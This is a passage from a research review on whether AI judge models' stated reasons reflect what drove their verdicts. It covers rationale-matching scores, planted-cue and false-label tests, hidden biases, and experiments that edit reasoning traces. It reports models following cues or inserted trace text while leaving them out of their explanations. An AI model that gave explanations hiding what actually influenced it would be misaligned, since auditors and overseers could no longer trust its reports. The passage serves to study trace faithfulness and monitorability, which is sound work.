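The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4. o3-mini's score was almost 50 per cent lower than o3's, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. Scores were almost identical when two quite different models did the matching. The judges' ranking was also similar on a separate set of creative-writing cases with other annotators.

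The figure of 0.4 is easier to use for ranking judges than as an absolute grade. A perfect judge that gives five reasons can score at most 5/7, or 0.71, on a case with seven human points. A second expert would also probably not list exactly the same points as the first, so the highest realistic score is even lower. The measure counts only the human points recovered, so a false reason lowers the score only by taking the place of one that might have matched.

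Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use a score that does penalise some false statements. If a judge gets m points right, leaves out u and misstates e, it scores

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

On a list of four points, a judge that gets two right and leaves out two scores 4/6, or 0.67. If it misstates one of the other two instead of leaving it out, it scores 4/7, or 0.57. Rationale consistency would be 0.5 in both cases. False claims about anything outside the list are still not penalized.

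### Why right verdicts often come with wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues call a correct verdict with unsound reasons "spurious correctness". Wang, Liu and colleagues call it "deceptive alignment", a term more often used for a model that hides its aims during training. That meaning may not apply here, since a judge can rely on emoji and headings without hiding anything.

Judges can reach correct verdicts for flawed reasons mainly because it is easy to pick the better of two answers by accident. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on HelpSteer3 and counted a critique as flawed if it did not match the core of the human critique. When the verdict was correct, the critique was still flawed in 26.1 per cent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2 per cent for RM-R1, a judge with 7 billion parameters.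 On mathematics problems, by comparison, correct answers with invalid solutions were extremely rare.

In one example, a judge model compared two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution. It correctly chose the account that covered the economic crisis, inequality and Enlightenment ideas. Its stated reasons were that both accounts were factually correct but this one was better structured. The human critic had rejected the other account as inaccurate because it blamed the revolution mainly on the weakness of Louis XVI, a problem the judge missed.

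A simple calculation shows why the number of possible answers matters. Suppose a model reasons soundly in a share s of cases and is then always right, and otherwise has a probability g of being right anyway. The share of its correct answers that come from unsound reasoning is

(1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

If s is 0.6 and there are two possible verdicts, so that g is 0.5, this share is 0.2 / 0.8, or 25 per cent. If the model has to produce a number instead and has a one per cent chance of getting it right by accident, the share is 0.004 / 0.604, or less than one per cent, even though the model reasons equally well in both cases.

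For two-way verdicts, the same assumptions give an expected share of (1 − a) / a, where a is the judge's accuracy. The table compares this estimate with what Wang, Wang and colleagues found. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Expected share of correct verdicts with flawed reasons | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1 | 22 | 26.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4 | 24 | 33.6 |
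| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters | 65.0 | 54 | 44.2 |

The estimate matches the order and roughly matches the sizes, so lucky guesses could account for much of the problem. It is too low for Claude, perhaps because the human critique lacked some of Claude's valid reasons. Judges also do not guess at random. Choosing the longer answer, for example, may be correct more than half the time.

Developers who train models on mathematics often remove true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer. A judge that compares two answers must choose between them, so the alternative is to check its reasons as well as its verdict.

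### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

In the combined reward that Wang, Liu and colleagues used with GRPO, the score for the reasons is average precision:

reward = average precision × (1 if the verdict is correct, 0 otherwise)

Average precision is higher when the matching reasons come early in the list. At each reason that matches one of the human expert's points, the metric calculates the fraction of reasons so far, including that one, that match. It then adds these fractions and divides the sum by the number of points the expert made. If the expert made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If the third and fourth match instead, the score is (1/3 + 2/4) / 4, or 0.21. If the judge's verdict is wrong, the reward is zero in both cases.

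The table shows rationale consistency as a percentage before and after training. The training data came from HelpSteer3, so the creative-writing cases test whether the improvement carries over to other data.

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 23.9 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 21.1 | 16.8 |
| Combined reward | 37.2 | 25.3 |

Rewarding only the verdict made the reasons worse, as Lai and colleagues also found for one of their judges. The combined reward raised scores a lot on HelpSteer3 but by only 1.4 points on creative writing, so part of the HelpSteer3 gain seems to come from learning what its experts tend to mention.

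Before training, 18 per cent of the reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other. This share rose to 62 per cent with the verdict-only reward and fell to almost zero with the combined reward. Wang, Wang and colleagues saw a similar change in vocabulary when they added a bonus for matching human critiques to the reward for a correct verdict. Their judge used words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often than a judge trained on verdicts alone, which favoured "comprehensive" and "clear".

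The combined reward also raised the accuracy of Wang, Liu and colleagues' larger judge on JudgeBench, from 75.7 per cent with the verdict-only reward to 82.0 per cent. A model trained with that judge's verdicts scored 69.1 per cent on a creative-writing benchmark, compared with 62.0 per cent for a model trained with the verdict-only judge. Better reasons may have led to better verdicts. But the human points also gave the judge information in training about which faults mattered, and it could have used that information without relying on the reasons it wrote.

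### Human reasons as a standard

Human reasons can leave out valid points. In the survey tool case, the annotator preferred A because it was richer and more detailed. Gemini objected that A's selling points were not unique, which is relevant to the request but absent from the annotator's reasons. A comparison with those reasons would count this objection as a mismatch. *PRIMEAPE* has only one annotator for each pair, so it cannot show whether a second person would have raised the same objection.

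People may also rationalise. The annotators for *PRIMEAPE* chose a preference and then wrote a rationale for it, and a judge's explanation is suspect when it is written in that order. Where people disagree, there may be no single set of human reasons to compare with the judge's. Wang, Liu and colleagues started with 350 creative-writing cases, each with three annotators, and kept the 207 on which the annotators agreed, so their scores describe only the clearer cases.

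Models can be less accurate at assessing critiques when they have no human reasons to compare them with. Wang, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect, then tested whether other models could tell which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 73 per cent of the critiques when it assessed them directly and 92 per cent when it compared them with the core human points. With the same help, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 27 to 73 per cent. Sun and colleagues, who score rationales without human reasons, point out that a rationale can be valid without resembling the human one, and that one resembling it may still rest on false claims.

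Even if a judge's reasons perfectly matched sound human reasons, that would not show what produced its verdict. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a judge only for its reasons, and not for correct verdicts, it learned to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

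## Experiments that change the case and check what the stated reasons admit

To find out what affects a judge's verdict, researchers change one detail of the case and have the judge rule again. Usually they keep both answers the same and change a cue, such as a label describing the author. If verdicts shift more than chance would explain, the cue influenced them. The researchers then check whether the judge's stated reasons mention the cue.

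### The planted-cue test

The method comes from research on question-answering models. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority. The features influenced the models' answers, but the step-by-step explanations did not mention them. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran the test with six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions, on models that write long reasoning traces. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer.

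*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The suggested answer was always wrong. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model gave a different answer without it and switched to the suggested answer with it. This happened in 10,276 of 35,856 runs. The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, and the rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 per cent, almost double its earlier figure. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

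These rates depend heavily on how researchers read the traces. For Young's main figures, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace relied on the hint. A keyword search, with three other models deciding the unclear cases, gave 82.6 per cent overall. For the professor's opinion, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 53.9 per cent and the keyword method gave 97.3 per cent. A trace that quotes the professor and then argues for the same answer on other grounds would pass the keyword search, but a stricter reader might reject it.

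A model can also switch to the suggested answer by chance. *CRoS* (2026) makes this less likely by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. If the model then switches to the specific wrong answer the hint suggests, chance is an unlikely explanation.

More recent experiments use subtler cues. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, on contested questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt revealed the user's leanings, either in a plain summary or in raw material such as emails. This text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as if the model had looked it up.

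When an answer matched the user's preference, the researchers checked whether the trace stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user. Mentioning the preference was not enough. For all 15 models, traces stated this decision less often when the preference was implicit rather than explicit, and less often when it came from a tool result rather than a user message. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. Some answers may have matched the preference by coincidence, with no decision to report. Still, the result matters for judges that grade long documents or records of an agent's work, where a cue may be buried in the material.

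### False labels on the answers

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) applied the test to two judge models, and *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended it to six. Both studies used 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5, a collection of questions and plain-language answers from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. The researchers added false labels below each pair, such as labels dating the first response to 2025 and the second to 1950. They swapped the labels and ran the same pair again. Each time, the judge returned its choice and a brief reason.

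With the "2025" label on the first response, GPT-4o chose that response in 72 of the 100 ELI5 pairs. With the labels swapped, it chose the first response in 42. The verdict shift rate is the difference:

0.72 − 0.42 = 0.30

None of GPT-4o's rationales mentioned the dates.

Both papers also define the verdict shift rate as the proportion of verdicts that flip, which differs from the shift they report. Suppose the judge follows the newer label in *a* pairs, choosing whichever response carries it, and follows the older label in *b* pairs. The reported shift is *a* − *b*, but the number of flipped verdicts is *a* + *b*. For GPT-4o, *b* could be anything from 0 to 28, so between 30 and 86 verdicts flipped. The reported 30 per cent is therefore the minimum flip rate, and many verdicts could flip in opposite directions even when the reported shift is near zero.

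The table shows the effect of the date labels on five of the six judges. Shifts are in percentage points, and mentions are percentages of all rationales.

| Judge | ELI5: shift to newer | ELI5: date mentioned | LitBench: shift to newer | LitBench: date mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46 | 31 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57 | 29 | 5 |
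| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on the stories without mentioning the date. Labels describing the author as educated or uneducated shifted Qwen3-235B by 74 points on the stories, and 13 per cent of its rationales mentioned the labels. Tapwal and colleagues found that false labels affected both the rankings and the explanations of judges comparing summaries. They also tested a way of fixing the evidence before the verdict.

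Qwen3-235B's 57 per cent is harder to interpret than GPT-4o's zero because it covers all 200 rationales, including those for pairs on which the date made no difference. If the verdict flipped on 32 pairs, those pairs account for 64 rationales, and the 114 rationales that mentioned the date could include all of those 64 or none. GPT-4o's zero is unambiguous because at least 30 of its verdicts changed with the labels and none of its rationales mentioned the labels.

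A judge can also mention a cue that has little effect on its verdicts. Qwen3-235B referred to the author's supposed ethnicity in 46 per cent of its ELI5 rationales, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points, which could be chance with 100 pairs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which measures how often models acknowledge biases, warns that such remarks may reflect general caution. Distinguishing general caution from acknowledgment of a bias would require comparable cases without the bias.

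These experiments are weak evidence about extended thinking. The six judges in the later study do not write long traces, and the prompt listed the choice before the reason, so they presumably chose first. They were also asked for "a brief explanation of why this response is better", which encourages them to describe the response's merits and leave out other influences. If they had written traces, the traces might have mentioned the labels. In Young's experiment, a keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of traces but 28.6 per cent of final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of its traces and in none of its answers.

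A judge assessing correctness could also reasonably consider the date label, because a scientific explanation from 1950 is more likely to be outdated than one from 2025. A complete rationale would then have to mention the label. Considering the date is much harder to justify for short stories, where the labels also shifted verdicts.

### What silence about a cue leaves open

A rationale that leaves out a cue may still state reasons that helped produce the verdict, because the cue can affect how the model weighs those reasons. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) added one sentence about the applicant's religion to a loan application and left the finances unchanged. In one version, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the applicant's debts as a decisive problem. In the other, it decided that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed them. The assessment of the debts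 may well have determined each decision, but the rationale did not disclose that religion had affected that assessment.

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for such influences without choosing them in advance. A language model read a few applications and proposed factors that might matter. It wrote two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without. For each factor, the researchers compared how many decisions changed in its favour with how many changed against it. They reported the factor as a hidden bias if the imbalance was statistically significant and the model making the decisions cited the factor in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where its decision changed. A model that dismissed the factor as irrelevant still counted as citing it.

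Across seven models and three tasks (hiring, lending and university admissions), they found biases involving gender, race and religion, as well as some that earlier researchers had not looked for, such as fluency in Spanish. In hiring, the effects were mostly between 3 and 5 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often and cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the changed decisions. These effects are much smaller than the date labels' effects, but the models were responding to ordinary features of an application rather than a planted statement about quality.

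Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers often mistake an incomplete trace for an unfaithful one. With three small models, they reproduced the usual result: at least 80 per cent of the traces failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. They then sampled 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. If c of n traces mention it, the chance is

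1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. For the professor's opinion, this reached about 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B with 16 traces and stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. When the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares, extra samples hardly helped.

Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as evidence that many traces are just incomplete. However, even if each trace had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it about 89 per cent of the time. Gemma can evidently mention the professor, but someone who reads a single trace will usually not learn of the professor's influence. Zaman and Srivastava do show that when a trace omits a cue, this is not enough to dismiss its other stated reasons, which need to be tested separately.

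### Changing the facts that an explanation names

One such test changes the facts named in the explanation and checks whether the decision changes too. Arunkumar V, whose example of a family with two obstacles to public housing appeared earlier, gives an exact condition for this. Let R₁, R₂ and so on be the sets of facts that are each enough for a denial. Let C be the set of facts that the explanation names and the applicant could change without asking for something else. Changing the facts in C can reverse the denial only if

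C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i

C must include at least one fact from every reason. The explanation that named only the family's assets failed this condition because it left out the home.

Arunkumar V applied the condition to explanations by 20 models. On denials that had several reasons, the most advanced models named enough facts in 92 to 99 per cent of explanations, while open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters did so in 23 to 70 per cent. Turning on thinking, or increasing the reasoning effort, raised the rates of four open models from between 40 and 77 per cent to between 89 and 99 per cent. Rates fell as the number of reasons grew. When a denial had four or more reasons, six of nine sets of results from reasoning and advanced models were below 80 per cent.

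The condition requires only that some change to the named facts would work. When three small models were asked what the applicant should change, 25 to 34 per cent of their explanations met the condition. Following the advice exactly as written worked in only 17 to 21 per cent of cases.

In these experiments, fixed rules made the decision and the language model only explained it. The results therefore concern how useful an explanation is, not whether a model faithfully reports how it reached its own decision. But the same logic applies when a judge explains its own verdict, since an answer's error and its length may each be enough for the judge to reject it. If correcting the error it cited doesn't change the verdict, the judge's stated reasons are incomplete but not necessarily false.

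*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model can make a small edit to a text that changes its own classification of it. Each doubling in model size was associated with a gain of 12 percentage points in the success rate. But a model can succeed without special knowledge of its own reasoning, just as most people could edit a favourable film review so that another reader would call it unfavourable. The larger models' edits also overlapped more with the passages that people considered important, so general competence may explain much of the gain.

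### Predicting behaviour from explanations

The strongest evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from prediction. Mayne and colleagues, whose main results appeared earlier, had observer models predict another model's decisions on similar cases, once without its explanation and once with it. They calculated the gain as

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

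If an explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70 to 80.5 per cent, it removes 35 per cent of the observer's errors, so the gain is 0.35 (0.105 / 0.30). This is close to the best result among the 18 models tested.

Earlier experiments were harder to interpret. Mayne and colleagues point out that Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, measured observers' accuracy only when they had the explanation, so the observers might have done as well without it. Some of the new cases also required other knowledge. In one, a model supported its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the observer had to predict whether it would say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation doesn't indicate how much the model would say a dollar bill weighs. Mayne and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by using real records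 that differed from the original case in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar comparison with human observers as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive.

The gain ranged from 6 per cent on moral dilemmas to 42.8 per cent on diabetes. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models did not always give the same answer to the same case. The measured gain for Qwen3-32B was 35.6 per cent, but even an observer who knew its most likely answer to every case could have achieved only 77.8 per cent. Gemma 3 models, which do not write a reasoning trace, also explained their own decisions better than other models explained them, by 1.7 percentage points. The advantage of self-explanation therefore cannot come entirely from a model having seen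 its own trace.

Mayne and colleagues criticise planted-cue tests because the tests work only while models follow the cues, which they say is becoming less common. That may be true of the most advanced models, but many others still follow them. The open-weight models Young tested switched to the suggested answer in 20 to 45 per cent of runs on average, depending on the model.

The two kinds of test can give different results without contradicting each other. The cases that Mayne and colleagues used differ mainly in features that plausibly matter to the decision, and a model's explanation often shows how it weighs those features. The explanation can help predict the model's decisions in these cases even if it omits the influence of an author label, because the label never changes in the prediction test. A judge's rationales might therefore help an auditor predict how it treats factual errors,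 but not how it responds when one of the answers is labeled as an expert's. No experiment described here has measured how well rationales help predict the verdicts of judges comparing two pieces of free text, and Mayne and colleagues call the extension to such text an open problem.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two approaches by training a model to write traces from which an observer can predict what it would answer without the cue. In one example, the user's opinion changed the model's answer from "yes" to "no". Before training, the trace did not mention the opinion. After training, the model still answered "no", but its trace gave the reasons for "yes" and then stated that the model would defer to the user.

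### Comparison with human judges

People also leave influences out of their written reasons. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compared GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges from an earlier experiment by the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. Each judge decided an appeal against a conviction for aiding war crimes. In some versions of the case, the defendant regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, while in others he showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal. The versions also differed in whether an earlier ruling favoured upholding or overturning the conviction.

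The federal judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant (95 per cent confidence interval: 8 to 61). None of their written reasons mentioned sympathy, and in three cases the reasons seemed to support the opposite decision. However, the judges had only an hour and wrote 93 words on average.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the date labels. Each federal judge decided only one version, so the experiment can show a difference between groups but not which individual judges were swayed by sympathy. The sample was small, and the judges upheld the conviction somewhat more often when the earlier ruling favoured overturning it, which may be noise. Posner and Saran also note that remorse could arguably bear on the defendant's state of mind at the time of the crime, which would make it legally relevant.

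Posner and Saran had GPT-4o decide the same appeal 100 times, using summaries of the longest documents. It generally followed the earlier ruling, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. When they instead asked it, as a legal scholar, whether the trial court had been right, the defendant's character did affect its answers, but its rationales did not mention this either. The direction of the effect is unclear, because they report that GPT-4o agreed more often with the sympathetic defendant's conviction but also describe the result as closer to the federal judges' behaviour.

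Posner and Saran doubt that training a model on published legal opinions would teach it to consider sympathy, since judges do not write about it. The same problem affects judge models trained to match human rationales. If something influenced the human graders and they did not write it down, a judge model could reproduce their reasons perfectly without mentioning it.

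## Experiments on the reasoning trace and on the model's internal activity

Changing a cue can show that the cue affected a verdict, but not whether the reasoning trace did. To test the trace, researchers edit it while keeping the case the same, then check whether the model's answer changes. Other researchers measure the model's internal activity. Most of these experiments use questions with definite answers rather than pairs of texts to compare, so applying the results to judge models requires some extrapolation.

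### Editing the trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) devised the four standard edits in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Suppose a judge compares the two answers about how long light takes to reach the Earth. The judge writes in its trace that answer B gives 13 seconds for the Moon, that the right figure is about 1.3 seconds, and that A is therefore more accurate. The table shows each edit applied to this trace.

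| Edit | In this example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short | Stop after "B gives 13 seconds for the Moon" and ask for the verdict | Whether the judge had already settled on its verdict |
| Insert an error | Change 1.3 to 13 and let the judge continue from there | Whether the verdict depends on the content of the trace |
| Paraphrase | Reword the opening and let the judge continue | Whether the exact wording carries hidden information |
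| Use filler | Replace the whole trace with dots | Whether extra tokens help regardless of their content |

Lanham and colleagues tested the edits on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The next table covers four of the sets. For each of the two edits, it shows the approximate average share of answers that changed, across all the points in the trace where the researchers made the edit. Accuracy is in per cent.

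| Questions | Trace cut short | Error inserted | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| Logical reasoning (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The model relied on its trace for algebra but hardly at all for easy science. In one algebra problem, 30 per cent of a population owned a television, and 24 per cent of those owners had at least four. The researchers changed 24 to 20 in the trace. The model calculated 6 per cent from the false figure, found that this was not among the options, and picked 4.67 per cent instead of the correct 7.2.

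On LogiQA, the trace often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so a small accuracy gain does not mean the trace has little effect on the answer.

Filler did not raise accuracy on any of the eight sets, and paraphrasing hardly lowered it. This model therefore benefited from the readable content of its traces, not from extra computation or a hidden code. However, the traces averaged only four sentences, and the model predates those trained to write long traces.

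Reliance on the trace also varied with model size and problem difficulty. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, larger models relied less on the trace, and models of a given size relied on it less when the sums were easier. If judges behave the same way, a strong judge's verdict on an easy case is the least likely to depend on its trace.

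Counting changed answers misses smaller effects. *LIFT* (2025) uses a graded version of the cutting test, which compares the probability of the answer with and without the rest of the trace:

score for step i = log p(answer | question, full trace) − log p(answer | question, steps before i)

Suppose the judge gives its verdict a probability of 0.90 after the full trace. If the probability is already 0.85 before the judge writes about the Moon, the score is log(0.90 / 0.85), or about 0.06, and the rest of the trace added little. If the probability is 0.45 at that point, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. Inserted errors can make the text so unnatural that the model behaves oddly for that reason alone, and cutting the trace also avoids this problem.

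A model that can answer correctly without its reasoning trace may still be influenced by it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters on yes/no questions. One set asked whether a sentence contained an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima. Replacing the trace with dots changed between 2 and 14 per cent of correct answers, depending on the model. Replacing it with a similar trace that implied the wrong answer changed between 52 and 78 per cent. If the same holds for judges, a mistake in the trace can change a verdict that the judge would have reached correctly with no trace at all.

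### Cues that act through the trace

A cue can affect an answer directly, or by changing what the model writes in its trace. Zaman and Srivastava separated the two routes with mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect between a direct path and one that runs through an intermediate step. Let T₀ be the trace that a model writes without the cue, T₁ the trace that it writes with the cue, and p the probability of the answer that the cue favours. Averaged over many cases,

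direct effect = p(cue, T₀) − p(no cue, T₀)

indirect effect = p(no cue, T₁) − p(no cue, T₀)

Suppose a judge gives answer A a 0.30 chance of being better. The researchers add a label crediting A to an expert but keep the original trace, and the probability rises to 0.40. They then remove the label and supply the trace that the judge wrote when the label was present, and the probability is 0.65. The label's direct effect is 0.10, and its indirect effect, through the trace, is 0.35. The label therefore influences the judge mostly by changing the trace, even if the trace never mentions the label.

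Zaman and Srivastava applied this to traces that did not mention a hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. A hint hidden in metadata mostly acted directly, while black squares marking the suggested answer mostly acted through the trace. But for Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the traces written with the metadata present made the suggested answer less probable.

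They also used the filler test on traces that did not mention a hint that had influenced the answer. Replacing the trace with dots changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings. For the two larger models, the figure reached 72 per cent with the black squares but was close to zero in most settings with the metadata. The model that checked the traces for mentions of the hint was unreliable, finding only 31 per cent of the mentions that people found. But the filler results held when the researchers kept only traces that contained none of the hint's words.

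Both tests support the earlier point that a trace can leave out a cue and still give reasons that helped produce the verdict.

### Reasoning inserted into the trace

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They chose 50 requests for which one item almost always appeared in the list. They then wrote the start of the trace themselves, including a decision to leave that item out, and the model continued the trace and wrote its list. Some of the inserted reasons were plausible, such as that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. Others were extreme, such as that Einstein was a human and the model hated humans.

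Afterwards the researchers asked the model why it had not mentioned the item. They counted an explanation as disclosure only if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Item listed: no insertion | Item listed: extreme reason | Item listed: plausible reason | Extreme reason disclosed | Plausible reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
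| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

The insertions changed most of the lists, so text in a trace can determine an answer. The models then usually gave a reason other than the inserted text. One said it had left Einstein out because he overshadowed other scientists who also deserved a mention.

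The disclosure rates may be too low for DeepSeek-R1, which often listed the item despite the insertion. One passage in the paper describes the follow-up question as going only to responses that omitted the item, and another describes it as going to all 30,000 responses. If it went to all of them, DeepSeek-R1 could have disclosed the plausible reason for up to 63 per cent of the lists that omitted the item (35.3 / 56.4). The same calculation gives only about 7 per cent for extreme reasons.

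An inserted command such as "I must avoid Einstein" is also much blunter than the reasons models normally write, so the experiment is better evidence of what a trace can do than of what it usually does. The finding about explanations applies more readily to judges. If a developer keeps only a judge's verdict and asks for reasons later, the judge may give reasons that played no part in the verdict, even when the real ones are in the discarded trace. This fits Young's finding that models mention hints far more often in their traces than in their final answers.

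### When a model cannot do without the trace

There is a general argument that some traces must be part of the computation that produces the answer. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If a problem needs a longer chain of steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. So if a model reliably fails at a task without a trace and succeeds with one, the trace must have contributed to the answer.

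*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) reports accuracy figures that show where this argument applies. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in per cent on five of the paper's 25 tasks.

| Task | Direct answer | With trace |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 9 | 85 |
| Arithmetic with several steps | 0 | 66 |
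| Whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 74 | 79 |
| Which phrase is sarcastic | 62 | 71 |
| Film recommendations | 63 | 53 |

Llama needed a reasoning trace to do the arithmetic, but it could usually judge the sentence about sport without one, and the trace made its film recommendations worse. Many of a judge's comparisons are more like the last two tasks than like arithmetic.

The accuracies that Jayarao and colleagues reported for their largest judge allow a rough estimate of how often thinking corrects a real judge's verdict. Thinking must have corrected the verdict on between 19.0 and 22.9 per cent of reasoning questions. The lower bound is the gain in accuracy, and the upper bound is the error rate without thinking. On ordinary chat comparisons, the range is only 1.0 to 4.9 per cent. For most of the chat verdicts, the argument from difficulty therefore gives no reason to think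 that the trace contributed to the verdict.

A trace may be incomplete even when the judge needs it to reach a verdict. For example, a judge may need its trace to check a calculation, yet favour an answer labelled as an expert's without mentioning the label. People may also misread the relevant part of the trace, although the paraphrasing test found no sign of a hidden code in the model that Lanham and colleagues studied.

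Mehrafarin and Konstas also found that a model can reach the right answer without writing a full trace. They copied the model's internal states from various points in a trace into a run without a trace, and recorded which states led to the correct answer. For each question, they combined the successful and unsuccessful states into a direction, and turned the model's last internal state before a direct answer in that direction. Llama's average accuracy over the 25 tasks rose from 46 to 85 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for ordinary traces, and it wrote 19 tokens per question instead of 197.

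This does not refute the argument from difficulty. The researchers built a separate direction for each question from that question's own trace, and they used the correct answer to select the states. A single direction averaged over all the questions in a task gave no improvement. The model still wrote out short intermediate steps when it had to calculate something.

The argument matters to a dispute about how far to trust traces. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe reading traces as a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in August 2025 that traces can be informative even when they fail tests of faithfulness. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) took the opposing position in their title, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*.

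The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. According to Zaman and Srivastava, both hold that traces are useful for detecting undesired behaviour, but that they shouldn't be relied on alone and should be checked against the model's internal workings. Much of the disagreement comes from what people want a trace for. Someone watching for a harmful plan that takes many steps to work out can reasonably expect signs of it in the trace. An auditor checking a single verdict needs the reasons that produced it, but the judge may have been able to reach that verdict without writing anything. The objection from Barez and colleagues is therefore stronger for easy verdicts.

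### Decoding an answer before the trace begins

If a judge model can reach an easy verdict without a reasoning trace, its internal activity might reveal the verdict before it writes the trace. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as the verdict, from these activations. Steering means changing the activations while the model runs to see whether its output changes.

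Cox and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the trace, and tried to predict the model's eventual yes or no. Their probe used the difference between two averages:

w = mean activations before "yes" answers − mean activations before "no" answers

The closer a new case's activations pointed in the direction w, the more strongly the probe predicted "yes". The researchers measured the probe's success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The table shows the range of AUCs across the five models and the results of editing the trace.

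| Questions | Probe's AUC before the trace | Answers changed by removing the trace | Answers changed by a misleading trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
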